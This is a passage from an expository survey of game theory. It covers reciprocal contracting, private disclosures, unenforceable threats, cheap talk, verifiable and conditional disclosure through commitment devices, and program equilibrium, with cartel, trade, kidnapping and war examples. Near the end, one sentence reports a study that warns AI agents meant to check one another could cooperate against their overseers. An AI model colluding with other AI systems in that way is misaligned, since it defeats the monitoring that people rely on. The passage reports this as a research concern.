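Peters and Szentes's players can communicate their types only in public, through the contracts they submit. Peters (2012), in *Reciprocal Mechanisms*, removes this restriction with a game in which each player's first move has a public and a private part. The public part is a proposal that specifies what every player should do for each combination of types, and how the others should punish anyone who refuses. The private part is a declaration of the player's type and a random number. What happens next depends on the proposals:

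- If all the proposals agree, everyone sees the declarations, and the agreed plan binds all the players.
- If exactly one player proposes something different, the others see all the declarations and must carry out the punishment. The dissenter learns nothing about their types and chooses an action freely.
- In any other case, the declarations stay private and nobody is bound.

The players can also exchange private messages before those still free to choose an action do so. Peters shows that with four or more players, this game sustains every outcome a central designer could. The designer's punishment may include advice to the dissenter about which action to take, and this advice can depend on the punishers' types. With at least three punishers, the dissenter can follow the advice that all, or all but one, of them give, so no single punisher can change the outcome by giving different advice.

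In the red and blue example, two bystanders with nothing at stake could join in making proposals, bringing the number of players to four. Player 2 would then have to dissent without knowing player 1's type, and could expect a payoff of only 1.5. But the players would need a way to seal their declarations and later open them to everyone except one person, which a public register of contracts can't provide. DiGiovanni and Clifton address this by letting devices disclose a type only to players whose own devices meet certain conditions.

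*Reciprocal contracting* (Peters 2015) also applies the game to situations where an analyst can't see all the messages that players exchange and doesn't know which contracts they can enforce. If the unknown game is regular, every equilibrium outcome of it is also an equilibrium outcome of the reciprocal contracting game. In Peters and Szentes (2012), a game is regular if every player can always reach a position from which they can take any action without affecting what the others do. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and one of them can make a commitment that responds to the other's choice. This game isn't regular, because the other player can't change their action without changing the response. Games with definable contracts are regular, which Peters considers the key result of that 2012 paper.

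### Telling different people different things

In *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) study a related setting where principals, such as manufacturers, commit to rules for responding to messages from agents, such as retailers. The agents have private information, and a principal can make private disclosures, which means telling each agent something different about how her rule works.

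In one of their examples, two principals each earn 10 if their decisions fit each other and the state of the market, which only one agent knows. The second principal sends each agent a number, 1 or 2. She makes one decision if the numbers match, which happens two thirds of the time, and another if they don't. Neither agent can tell from a single number which decision she has made, but the first principal can work it out by asking both agents for their numbers and comparing them.

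The secrecy makes the informed agent willing to tell the truth. In one state of the market, telling the truth earns him 3 if the numbers match and 7.5 if they don't, while lying about the state earns him 5 if they match and 3.5 if they don't. If he knew that they matched, he would lie. Since he doesn't know whether they match, he expects 4.5 from either choice.

Attar and colleagues prove that without private disclosures, no equilibrium lets both principals earn 10, however many different messages the agents can send. This remains true even if each principal's rule can depend on the other's, as in reciprocal contracting. The principals could also solve the problem with a private channel between themselves, and the disclosures substitute for that channel.

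Private disclosures can also protect a deviator from punishment. In another example, two principals have directly opposed interests. Without disclosures, one equilibrium holds the second principal to 5, her lowest possible payoff. The first principal can hold her to 5 only by matching his decision to the state, which he has to learn from two informed agents. The second principal can prevent this by choosing her decision at random and telling only one of these agents. That agent then sometimes wants the same outcome as she does, so the first principal can't rely on that agent's reports. The other informed agent has to guess her decision, and if he thinks one decision is likely enough, he wants the first principal to act the same way in both states. The second principal can therefore guarantee herself at least 5⅙, so any agreement that relies on holding her to 5 fails once she can make private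 disclosures. Attar and colleagues show that this result also holds when the principals can make their contracts depend on each other's.

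## Reaching agreement when threats cannot be enforced

The devices and contracts described so far can force players to punish someone who never agreed to anything, even when this makes the punishers worse off. Ordinary contracts seldom do this. If a firm walks out of cartel talks, its rival has no contract forcing it to flood the market, so it will do whatever is most profitable. Celik and Peters study this weaker kind of commitment, in which a contract binds only if every player agrees to it. If anyone refuses, each player is free to choose any action in the base game.

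Failed talks can still change how people behave. Celik and Peters give the example of a couple who discuss marriage and can't agree. Neither has made a commitment, but if one took a hard line, the other may have doubts about their partner. An offer can reveal something about the type of the player who made it even if nobody accepts it, so the value of walking away depends on what the players have learned from the offers.

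### Two rounds of contracting

The players, who already know their own types, first submit offers simultaneously. Each offer contains a plan for everyone and an announcement about the player's own type. The announcement is a set of probabilities, such as "my cost is low with probability 0.8". The plan can depend on everyone's announcements.

If all the plans are identical, they become binding. In the second round, the players report their types and the plan determines their actions, using a jointly controlled lottery if it needs randomness. If any plan differs from the others, none takes effect, and the players choose their actions freely after seeing all the announcements. Peters's original reciprocal contracts, by contrast, let the other players bind themselves to punish a dissenter.

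Celik and Peters look for perfect Bayesian equilibria, so players must act in their own interest after a breakdown, given their beliefs. They show that it is enough to consider equilibria with accurate announcements, meaning that when a firm announces 0.8, its rivals are right to think that its cost is low with probability 0.8. This limits what announcements can do, because if half of all such firms have low costs, the announced probabilities must average 1/2.

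### What a player expects from walking away

Let V_i(t_i, r_i, β_−i) be what type t_i expects from the base game after a breakdown. Here r_i is what the others believe about player i after she refuses, and β_−i is what their own announcements lead people to believe about the others. No type wants to refuse if

x_i(t_i) ≥ E[V_i(t_i, r_i, β_−i)].

The right-hand side is an average over the announcements she might see, because she submits her offer before seeing anyone else's.

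This inequality replaces interim individual rationality. The other players can't choose a punishment policy, so only beliefs can make refusal less attractive. The refusal belief r_i can be anything, because nobody refuses in equilibrium and so no evidence contradicts it. Beliefs about the others must average out to the prior. (Celik and Peters assume that the base game has a single equilibrium for any given beliefs, or that there is some rule for selecting one.)

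In the trade example, both players get 0 after any breakdown, whatever they believe, so the rule with an expected surplus of 33⅓ doesn't need enforced threats.

### Breakdown profits in a cartel

Celik and Peters's main example is a game in which two firms choose how much of the same good to produce. The price is 80 minus their total output. Firm 1's unit cost is 48 or 56, and firm 2's is 52 or 80. The costs are independent, and each firm's two possible costs are equally likely. The firms can also pay each other, but neither will do so without a contract.

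After a breakdown, each firm takes 80, subtracts its own cost and its rival's expected output, and produces half of what is left. A firm 2 with cost 80 produces nothing. Let p be the probability that firm 1's cost is 48, and q the probability that firm 2's is 52. A low-cost firm 2 then produces

y₂ = (8 − 2p)/(1 − q/4).

Firm 1 produces 16 − q·y₂/2 if its cost is 48, and 12 − q·y₂/2 if it is 56. Each firm's expected profit is the square of its output.

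A firm does worse if its rival thinks its cost is high, because the rival then expects little competition and produces more. The harshest refusal belief about firm 1 is therefore p = 0. The table shows what firm 1 expects under this belief.

| Belief q about firm 2 | Output of a low-cost firm 2 | Firm 1's profit, cost 48 | Firm 1's profit, cost 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 256 | 144 |
| 0.5 | 9.14 | 188.08 | 94.37 |
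| 0.8 | 10 | 144 | 64 |
| 1 | 10.67 | 113.78 | 44.44 |

If firm 2's announcement reveals nothing, q stays at 0.5, and firm 1 won't accept less than 188.08 or 94.37, depending on its cost.

Suppose instead that a low-cost firm 2 always announces 0.8, while a high-cost one announces 0.8 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Four in five of the firms that announce 0.8 then have low costs, so the announcement is accurate. Firm 1 sees a 0 with probability 3/8 and a 0.8 with probability 5/8. If it refuses, it expects

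3/8 × 256 + 5/8 × 144 = 186 if its cost is 48, and

3/8 × 144 + 5/8 × 64 = 94 if its cost is 56.

Both figures are lower than before, although firm 1 now knows more about its rival. Adjusting its output to the announcement is worth 3.75 to firm 1. But firm 2 knows that firm 1 has seen the announcement. A low-cost firm 2 that has announced 0.8 expects firm 1 to produce less, so it produces 10 instead of 9.14. This reduces firm 1's profit by 5.83 if its cost is 48 and by 4.12 if its cost is 56, in both cases more than it gains by adjusting. Celik and Peters describe this as punishing the deviator by "force-feeding him the information".

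Firm 1 has no reason to do the same to firm 2. A low-cost firm 2 that refuses expects at least 49 if firm 1's announcement reveals nothing, and this would rise to 50 if firm 1 revealed its cost exactly.

### An agreement that needs partial revelation

The firms' total profit is highest when only the lower-cost firm produces, at its monopoly output. The following agreement has them do this, with payments between them that leave firm 1 with exactly 186 or 94.

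| Costs of firms 1 and 2 | Output | Total profit | Firm 1 gets | Firm 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 and 52 | firm 1 makes 16 | 256 | 186 | 70 |
| 48 and 80 | firm 1 makes 16 | 256 | 186 | 70 |
| 56 and 52 | firm 2 makes 14 | 196 | 94 | 102 |
| 56 and 80 | firm 1 makes 12 | 144 | 94 | 50 |

Firm 2 expects a profit of 86 if its cost is low and 60 if it is high, so it is willing to take part. Firm 1 would refuse this agreement if firm 2's announcement revealed nothing. The firms could still produce the same quantities, but firm 1 would need a larger share of the profit, and firm 2's expected profit would fall from 73 to about 71.8. In this example, partial revelation therefore changes only how the firms share the profit, and only slightly.

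The payments in the table still need a correction, because firm 1 reports its cost after seeing firm 2's announcement. If firm 2 announces 0, a firm 1 with cost 48 gets 186 by reporting honestly. If it claims a cost of 56 instead, it makes 12 units, pays 50 to firm 2 and keeps 190. Firm 1 wouldn't gain from lying if it didn't know firm 2's cost, because the lie yields only 94 when firm 2's cost is low.

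Extra payments that depend on firm 2's announcement solve this. If firm 2 announces 0, firm 1 gets 5 more for reporting 48 and 5 less for reporting 56. If firm 2 announces 0.8, firm 1 gets 3 less for reporting 48 and 3 more for reporting 56. Celik and Peters use 10.8 and 6.48 instead of 5 and 3, but the smaller amounts are enough. When firm 2 announces 0, a low-cost firm 1 now gets 191 if it reports honestly and 185 if it lies. The extra payments average zero for each type of firm 1, since 3/8 × 5 = 5/8 × 3. They also average zero for firm 2 whatever it announces, so a high-cost firm 2 is still willing to choose its announcement at random.

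### Which outcomes the players can reach

Celik and Peters prove that an outcome rule is an equilibrium outcome if and only if some refusal beliefs and some pattern of announcements satisfy three conditions:

- Every type expects at least as much as it would from refusing.
- No type gains by making an announcement meant only for other types.
- No type gains by misreporting after seeing the others' announcements.

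The last condition is stricter than ordinary incentive compatibility, which requires honesty to be a player's best choice only on average over what the others might reveal. Payments between the players can often make the stricter condition hold, as they did for the cartel. Celik and Peters show that payments can do this for any pattern of announcements if values are private, types can be ranked by how much they want some quantity, and a type that wants more of it never gets less, whatever the others' types. In the cartel, for example, lowering a firm's cost never reduces its output.

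Players who contract among themselves can have more options than a central designer who can't punish refusal. Suppose an outsider who doesn't know the firms' costs offers them a contract that every type will accept. Acceptance then reveals nothing, so firm 1 expects that if it refuses, it will have learned nothing about its rival. The designer must therefore promise it 188.08 or 94.37. In general, a designer whose contract every type accepts can achieve exactly what the players can achieve with uninformative announcements. In earlier work, Celik and Peters found that a designer can do more by offering a contract that some types reject, because accepting it then reveals something. But the players then sometimes fail to reach an agreement, whereas announcements can reveal types without preventing agreement.

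### When players can reject after talking

The cartel agreement works only because firm 1 commits before it sees the announcement. If firm 1 had a cost of 48 and could wait, it would leave after seeing an announcement of 0, since it would expect 256 from a breakdown and only 191 from the agreement. To prevent this, the agreement would have to give firm 1 the whole monopoly profit whenever firm 2 reported a high cost.

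Forges (2016), in *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games*, studies players who exchange free, unverifiable messages without a mediator and then decide whether to sign a contract. Agreements must then be posterior individually rational. After every message m that players send in equilibrium, each player who has to approve the contract must do at least as well by accepting as by rejecting:

x_i(t_i | m) ≥ V_i(t_i | m).

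Both sides of this inequality condition on what player i knows after message m, so a good outcome after one message can no longer make up for a bad outcome after a different message.

Sometimes no agreement meets this standard. *Sender-Receiver Games with Cooperation* (Forges and Horst, 2017) gives an example where player 1 has one of two types and sends a message to player 2, who then proposes a joint plan. If player 1 rejects it, both act freely. The table shows player 1's payoffs. Player 2 gets 4 from playing left against type 1 or right against type 2, and 0 otherwise.

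| | Type 1: left | Type 1: right | Type 2: left | Type 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| bottom | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose both types sometimes send the same message. Any plan player 2 proposes in reply gives the two types payoffs that total at most 4. If they reject it, type 1 can play top and type 2 bottom, and their payoffs then total 5 whatever player 2 does. So at least one type rejects.

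Now suppose the types send different messages. Player 2 then proposes left to type 1 and right to type 2, which gives each type at most 1. To stop type 1 from rejecting, player 2 must play left after a rejection. But type 2 could then claim to be type 1, reject the proposal, play bottom and get 4. So there is no agreement that player 1 always accepts.

Player 2 has no uniform punishment, since left is harshest for type 1 and right is harshest for type 2. The 2017 paper states that an agreement always exists in such games if player 2 has a uniform punishment that is a best choice under some belief. The published version, *Sender–receiver games with cooperation* (Forges and Horst, 2018), instead studies senders who hand over their decision before sending a message. *Strategic information transmission with sender's approval* (Forges and Renault, 2020) notes that the 2018 paper's method of proof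 doesn't apply when the sender can reject after talking. The 2017 claim is therefore best treated as unproven.

Forges and Renault study a simpler case, where a sender who rejects the proposal gets a fixed payoff and the receiver suffers badly. In one of their examples, a government negotiates with a kidnapper who may want prisoners released, want only money, or be an opportunist who values both. The smallest offers these types would accept are 30 prisoners, 40 units of money and 10 units of money respectively. An opportunist would pretend to want only money to get 40 units, so the government can learn only whether the kidnapper's motives are political. It offers 30 prisoners if they are and 40 units of money if not. Every type accepts, though the opportunist gets four times as much money as necessary.

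Forges and Renault prove that the players can always avoid rejection if the sender has only two types, or if the receiver's preferences over accepted proposals don't depend on the sender's type. If neither condition holds, agreement can be impossible even when the receiver could make an acceptable proposal to each type if she knew which one she faced. In the next example, the sender's payoff is listed first, and he gets 0 if he rejects.

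| Sender's type | Action a | Action b | Action c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2 | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | −2, 0 |
| 3 | −2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

No proposal suits all three types, because their payoffs from any action add up to −1. If every type revealed itself, the receiver would choose a for type 1, b for type 2 and c for type 3. Type 1 would then claim to be type 3, type 2 to be type 1, and type 3 to be type 2.

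Having two types send the same message doesn't help either. If types 1 and 2 share a message, the receiver answers with a. Type 3 must send a different message, which leads to b or c. If that message leads to c, type 1 prefers sending it to sending the shared one. It can lead to b only if type 2 sometimes sends it too, but type 2 prefers a. The same argument applies to the other pairs.

A mediator can solve the problem. He asks the sender for his type, picks one of the other two types at random, and tells the receiver that the sender's type is one of this pair. She proposes a if the pair is 1 and 2, b if it is 2 and 3, and c if it is 1 and 3. Each type then has an expected payoff of 1/2 and gains nothing by lying.

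In the trade example, the right to reject does not by itself undermine the best rule. As in repeated play, honest players never want to reject under this rule, and being able to reject doesn't give anyone a reason to lie. The rule therefore still passes the truthfulness test when liars can reject bad prices. Forges (1998) calls this condition veto-incentive compatibility in *Ex Post Individually Rational Trading Mechanisms*.

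It would matter much more if the seller could choose the price after hearing from the buyer. If she told him her value was 100, he would ask for 100, so she would have no reason to reveal it. Both types of seller would then do best to ask for 100 whatever she said. They would sell only to a strong buyer, and the expected surplus would be 30 instead of 33⅓.

### Testing whether a threat is enforceable

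A threat should count only if it survives the following checks.

1. **Would the punisher carry it out anyway?** Compare the threatened action with each type of punisher's best action after a refusal. Keeping the good is in the seller's interest if the buyer doesn't pay. Firm 2 could leave firm 1 with nothing by making 32 units, which would push the price down to 48 or less. But even at 48, a firm 2 with cost 80 would lose 1,024 by doing this, so firm 1 can ignore the threat.

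2. **If not, does something outside the agreement force it to?** The commitment has to work without the refuser's signature, and the punisher must be unable to cancel it. A clause in the rejected cartel contract doesn't qualify. Firm 2 could instead deposit more than 1,024 with a third party, who would keep the money if it failed to make the 32 units.

3. **What will the punisher know or have revealed by then?** Forges and Horst change their example so that player 2 must also approve the plan and gets 4 from playing left against top or right against bottom. Player 1 reveals his type, and the plan has him play his better action while player 2 tosses a coin. Player 2 expects 2. If player 1 could bind himself to toss a coin after a rejection, player 2 would get no more than 2 by rejecting. Without that commitment, player 1 plays the better action for his type. Player 2 knows which one it is,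 matches it and gets 4.

4. **Does it depend on a convenient belief?** In the cartel, everyone takes refusal as a sign of high costs. If refusing left beliefs about firm 1 unchanged, firm 1 would expect about 194 or 99 with the same announcements from firm 2, and would reject the agreement. The belief isn't absurd, since a high-cost firm 1 loses nothing by refusing, but it needs a reason.

5. **Would both sides rather call it off?** A buyer with value 100 and a seller with cost 0 both lose if they don't trade. If they can start new talks after a refusal, the threat not to trade is weak, so they need a firm deadline or some other obstacle to a later deal. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) applies this standard to an adviser and a decision-maker who meet repeatedly, and finds that the threats they can rely on depend on how far their interests conflict.

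If the threat still binds after a player refuses the agreement, the punishment test for binding devices applies. If it doesn't, a player who refuses gets the payoff they expect from playing the base game after a breakdown. If players can still reject the agreement after talking, it has to beat that payoff after every message.

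## Revealing a type only to players who reciprocate

Every agreement so far has had to make lying unprofitable, because nobody could check what a player said about her type. In the trade example, this requirement lowers the surplus by 1⅔ from a possible 35. But players can prove some kinds of private information. A seller can show a buyer his audited accounts, and a country can let foreign inspectors count its tanks. These are examples of verifiable disclosure, in which a player can withhold the proof but can't fake it.

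DiGiovanni and Clifton build this ability into the commitment devices. Each device still chooses an action, and it also chooses which other players receive proof of its owner's type. These devices let players sustain all payoffs that are feasible and interim individually rational, even those that are not incentive compatible. The devices are complicated, though, and players who can prove their types may not need them, because they could show each other the proof before they negotiate.

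### When silence gives a player away

Suppose a used car is worth 10, 20 or 30 to buyers, with equal probability, and the seller can prove which. Buyers pay what they expect the car to be worth. If no seller offered proof, buyers would pay 20, so a seller whose car is worth 30 would do better to prove it. Buyers would then pay only 15 for a car without proof, so a seller whose car is worth 20 would prove that too. Only the worst cars would then be sold without proof, and buyers would pay 10 for them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument of this kind in 1981, and economists call the process unraveling.

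Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, show how far the argument extends. They call a type in a group a worst-case type if no other member would gain by passing for it. If every group has one, the other players can assume that silence or a vague statement comes from the worst-case type among those it could have come from. Nobody then gains by being vague, so there is an equilibrium in which all players prove their types. To describe when this condition holds, they draw an arrow from each type to every type it would gain by passing for. Every group has a worst-case type exactly when the arrows never form a circle.

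In the trade example, a buyer with value 100 would like to pass for one with value 20, but not the other way round, so the worst-case type is the strong one. Suppose the players can first prove their types and then use devices to trade at the halfway prices of 10, 50 and 90. Each side assumes that a silent player is strong. A buyer with value 20 who proves it expects 5. If she stays silent, the seller's device sets a price of at least 50, so she refuses and gets nothing. A buyer with value 100 cannot prove a low value, so she trades at 50 or 90 and expects 30, whether she speaks or not. The same reasoning applies to the seller, except that the high-cost type offers the proof. All efficient trades take place, and the expected surplus is 35.

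Efficient trade is possible even if only the seller can prove his cost. It failed before because the strong types' rents added up to 40, with 20 for each side, and the surplus was only 35. If a seller has to prove a cost of 80 to get the price meant for that cost, a low-cost seller needs no rent, and the surplus covers the buyer's 20. The price can then be 40 when both players are strong, 20 when only the seller is, and 80 when only the buyer is. A buyer with value 100 expects (60 + 20)/2 = 40 if she is honest and 80/2 = 40 if she claims a value of 20.

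These arrangements require the players to settle in advance how the price will respond to their types. If the seller names a price after seeing the buyer's proof, a buyer who proves a value of 20 has to pay 20 and gains nothing, so she may as well stay silent. If all buyers stay silent, the seller always asks for 100, and the expected surplus is again only 30. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, study games like this, where a player never strictly gains by proving her exact type. Unraveling is then only one of many possible outcomes. Any payoffs that the player could bring about by committing in advance to a rule for releasing information are also, at least approximately, equilibrium payoffs of disclosure without that commitment. For a seller who sets prices, they find that only efficient equilibria survive a refinement that favours truthful disclosure. In the trade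 example, the surplus returns to 35 if an indifferent buyer proves her value.

### When proof exposes a weakness

Plain disclosure can fail more seriously if a player can't prove one fact without revealing another. DiGiovanni and Clifton show this with a model of war adapted from Slantchev and Tarar. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory worth 1. If country 2 rejects the offer, they fight, the winner takes the whole territory, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Country 2 knows its own type, but country 1 thinks both are equally likely.

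A strong country 2 expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, and a weak one expects 0.2. Country 1 can therefore make an offer that both types accept or a lower one that only the weak type accepts.

| Country 1 offers | Country 1 gets if country 2 is strong | Country 1 gets if country 2 is weak | Country 1 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 (peace) | 0.4 (peace) | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 (war) | 0.8 (peace) | 0.5 |

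Country 1 offers 0.2, and war follows whenever country 2 is strong. In general, country 1 makes the low offer if the probability q of a strong type satisfies

q < (p_S − p_W)/(p_S − p_W + c₁ + c₂),

where p_S and p_W are the two types' chances of winning and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of war. Here the threshold is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

A strong country 2 could invite inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point, exposing it to the sneak attack described earlier. Suppose that if country 1 hits the weak point, it gains 0.05 and country 2 loses 0.15, while if it hits the wrong place, it loses 0.1. Country 1 then attacks only after an inspection. It would offer the strong country 2 0.6 and then attack, leaving country 2 with 0.45. Country 2 expects 0.6 from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

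Sceptical inference can't force a country to reveal the location of its weak point. A country whose weak point is in the north would like to pass for one whose weak point is in the south, and vice versa, so there is no worst-case type for others to infer from silence.

If there were no weak point, a strong country would be indifferent about proving its strength, like the buyer who proves a value of 20, because country 1 would offer it exactly the 0.6 it expects from war. DiGiovanni and Clifton say it would prefer to prove its strength, which is slightly too optimistic. It would strictly prefer to do so only if country 1 offered slightly more.

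Governments have faced the same problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control needs enough monitoring to detect cheating, but the same monitoring can show the other side how to attack. They conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use them to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited the building of large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

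### Devices that decide who learns what

Conditional disclosure lets a player give proof only to those who have committed to use it as agreed. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's construction, every player i has one agreed device, d_i, which all of i's types submit. The device can use its owner's type, but nobody can read the type off the device. Let μ be the outcome rule that the players want to carry out, and τ_j the punishment policy against player j from the interim test. Each device d_i then follows two rules:

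1. Prove i's type to every player k who submitted d_k, and show nothing to anyone else.
2. If all the others submitted their agreed devices, play i's part of μ(t). If exactly one player j didn't, play i's part of τ_j(t_−j).

Both rules depend only on which devices the other players submitted, not on what those devices decide, so the commitments aren't circular.

The devices also have the information they need. If everyone submits the agreed device, all the players receive proof of one another's types and can carry out μ(t). If there are three players and player 3 submits something else, players 1 and 2 still exchange proofs, so they can choose a punishment that depends on both their types. They send nothing to player 3, who has to act knowing only her own type.

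As in Forges's construction, interim individual rationality then ensures that a deviator of type t_j expects at most x_j(t_j). The punishment doesn't depend on her type, so it doesn't matter whether her device discloses it. She could see the others' types only by submitting the agreed device, which would also fix her action. In Peters and Szentes's model, by contrast, a player's contract reveals her type to everyone who reads it, including a player who has broken the agreement.

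Incentive compatibility is unnecessary because a player cannot submit a false type. In Forges's construction, a buyer with value 100 could choose the device labelled "value 20". Here she cannot, because the agreed device would have to prove that her value is 20. Her only alternative is a device that the others don't recognise, and the punishment deters that.

No other payoffs are possible in equilibrium because, as in Forges's theorem, players can decline to commit.

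DiGiovanni and Clifton write that the theorem covers all ex post efficient payoffs, but these still have to pass the punishment test. In the trade example, giving the buyer the good for free whenever the buyer values it above its cost would be efficient, but a seller with cost 80 would refuse. But at least one efficient rule always passes. It can be built from any equilibrium of the base game by replacing the inefficient outcome, for each combination of types that has one, with an efficient outcome that makes nobody worse off. Every type then expects at least its equilibrium payoff, which is the best it could do against the others' equilibrium strategies.

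### Avoiding the war

In the war example, country 2's device admits inspectors only if country 1's device offers country 2 a share equal to its chance of winning and leaves the weak point alone. Country 2 accepts the offer, so there is no war.

| | Expected payoff without the agreement | Expected payoff with it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong country 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Weak country 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Country 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

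Country 1 only breaks even under this division, which DiGiovanni and Clifton use. If a strong country 2 got 0.65 and a weak one 0.25, country 1 would expect 0.55, and everyone would be better off than without an agreement. Neither division is incentive compatible, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong if country 1 couldn't check.

Forges's devices can also keep the peace with these numbers, although DiGiovanni and Clifton say that efficiency requires conditional disclosure in this example. The devices could give country 2 a share of 0.6 whatever its strength, and commit it to fight over any other offer. Country 1 would then expect 0.4 from war, the same as it gets from this flat division. But the threat is extreme, since even a weak country 2 would have to fight over an offer of 0.5. If nothing enforces the threat, country 1 won't accept the flat division, because it can expect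 0.5 by making its own offer. The threat also fails if strong countries are rarer. With a 1 in 4 chance of facing one, country 1 would expect 0.5 even from certain war, which is more than the 0.4 it gets from the division. Conditional disclosure avoids war in all these cases.

### What each kind of disclosure can achieve

DiGiovanni and Clifton compare conditional disclosure with weaker abilities. They ask whether disclosure can depend on the other players' devices, and whether a player can prove part of a type without proving all of it. The table lists the conditions that, together with feasibility and interim individual rationality, are sufficient for players with commitment devices to sustain a payoff.

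| | Players can prove only their whole type | Players can also prove part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure can depend on the others' devices | nothing more | nothing more |
| Disclosure can't depend on them | full unraveling or incentive compatibility | full unraveling, or incentive compatibility for whatever stays hidden |

In the bottom row, the punishment test should use what players know after disclosure, because a deviator who has learned the others' types may be harder to punish.

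If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, the war example would belong in the bottom right cell. The weak point's location would stay hidden, but country 2 would have no reason to lie about it because the agreed division doesn't depend on it. A narrower inspection could then work as well as a conditional one. DiGiovanni and Clifton leave open when partial unraveling is enough to make efficient payoffs incentive compatible.

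Their other main example is an all-pay auction from a 2015 paper by Kovenock, Morath and Münster. Two firms bid for a prize. The higher bidder wins, but both pay their bids. Each firm's value for the prize is private and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The firms can prove their values before bidding, but there is an equilibrium in which neither does. A firm with value s then bids s²/2 and wins with probability s, so its expected payoff is s² − s²/2 = s²/2. For example, firms with values 0.8 and 0.5 bid 0.32 and 0.125, and the second firm loses but still pays its 0.125.

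With conditional disclosure, the firms can prove their values to each other and agree that the one with the higher value bids a tiny amount while the other bids nothing. They need proof because the firm with the lower value would gain by exaggerating. Under this agreement, a firm with value s expects a payoff of almost s², twice as much as before, and the firms' average combined payoff rises from 1/3 to almost 2/3.

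Commitment alone would achieve half of this gain. If both firms commit to bid nothing, a coin toss decides the winner, so a firm with value s has an expected payoff of s/2, and the average total payoff is 1/2. The firms can deter deviations by threatening to bid 1. Firms with values below 1/2 prefer the coin toss to the agreement with disclosure, because s/2 is then more than s².

### What the theorem assumes

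The theorem requires that every player be able to prove her exact type. Accounts may document a seller's cost, but few documents show the most a buyer would pay. It can also be unclear whether a silent player has any proof to offer. Suppose that half of the buyers with value 20 have no proof. If the seller assumes that every buyer without proof has value 100, these buyers don't trade, and the expected surplus falls to 32.5, below the 33⅓ that the players could reach without proof. The prices 20, 40 and 80 avoid the problem, because they require proof only from the seller. Ali and colleagues list two further obstacles to unraveling from earlier work. Disclosure may be costly, and the other side may be too naive to draw conclusions from silence.

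The player who receives the proof must also have no incentive to exploit it after the agreement takes effect. In the war example, country 1 still knows where the weak point is and would gain 0.05 by attacking it. A deposit of more than 0.05, which it would lose if it attacked, would deter it. Coe and Vaynman report that the superpowers mostly limited their Cold War agreements to weapons that each side could monitor on its own, which suggests that they struggled to make credible promises not to misuse inspections.

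The shared random signal causes a problem in the proof. DiGiovanni and Clifton let every device read the signal, including a deviator's, but the proof treats the deviator's action as independent of the punishers' random choices. If the punishment is random, her device could use the signal to predict it, which would benefit her in the variant of fight-or-relinquish with two styles of fighting. The punishers therefore need a source of randomness that she can't read. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that players without a trusted source could all use the same natural one. That would work for the agreed lottery but not for a random punishment, because the deviator could observe the natural source too. The problem doesn't arise in the trade example, where the punishment is simply a refusal to trade.

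The players also need to agree on how likely the types are, although this matters less than it did for the bets on correlated types. Suppose that country 1 is overconfident and thinks there is only a 1 in 4 chance that country 2 is strong. If country 1 can make its own offer after a breakdown, it expects 0.65 from doing so. It would therefore refuse the agreement that gives country 2 a share of 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak, from which it expects 0.6. But it would accept an agreement that gave country 2 a share of 0.65 if strong and 0.2 if weak, from which it expects about 0.69. Under this agreement, country 1 makes a large concession for peace only if country 2 is strong, which it considers unlikely.

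Finally, the devices still have to specify the same outcome. If country 1's device offers a strong country 0.65 and country 2's device requires 0.7, the inspectors stay out, and the countries may fight a war that lowers their combined payoff by 0.2 over a difference of 0.05.

### Work since 2023

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* aims its objection about revealing source code specifically at DiGiovanni and Clifton. Other recent work studies parts of their setting without extending the theorem. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency makes more cooperation possible. They treat this as a risk, because AI agents that are supposed to check one another could cooperate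 against their overseers. However, their programs learn about each other, not about a private valuation or cost.

A closer practical parallel to country 2's problem is selling an invention. A buyer won't pay for an invention he hasn't seen, but once he has seen it he can use it without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that both sides send AI agents into secure hardware, where the agents can examine the invention and negotiate. If the hardware is fully secure, neither side learns more about the other's secrets than the final result reveals. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), which has language models act as the seller's agent and decide what to disclose, describes hardware that releases the invention and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes everything if they don't.

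This protects the seller even if the buyer can't promise to ignore what he has learned. In the war example, a similar system could report only the agreed division of territory and keep the weak point secret. But secure hardware doesn't ensure that the inputs are true. An agent can inspect an invention and judge whether it works, but it may have nothing to inspect when a buyer claims that a good is worth only 20 to her.

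## Turning the commitments into programs

Devices and programs that recognise only exact copies can fail to cooperate just because their wording differs. A program could instead run the other program and copy its action. But if both players submit such a program, the two programs run each other without end, and neither returns an action.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) breaks this loop with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two copies meet, every call has a chance ε of ending the chain of simulations, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last call cooperates and each earlier one copies it, so both players cooperate. The chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 19 for ε = 0.05 and 99 for ε = 0.01.

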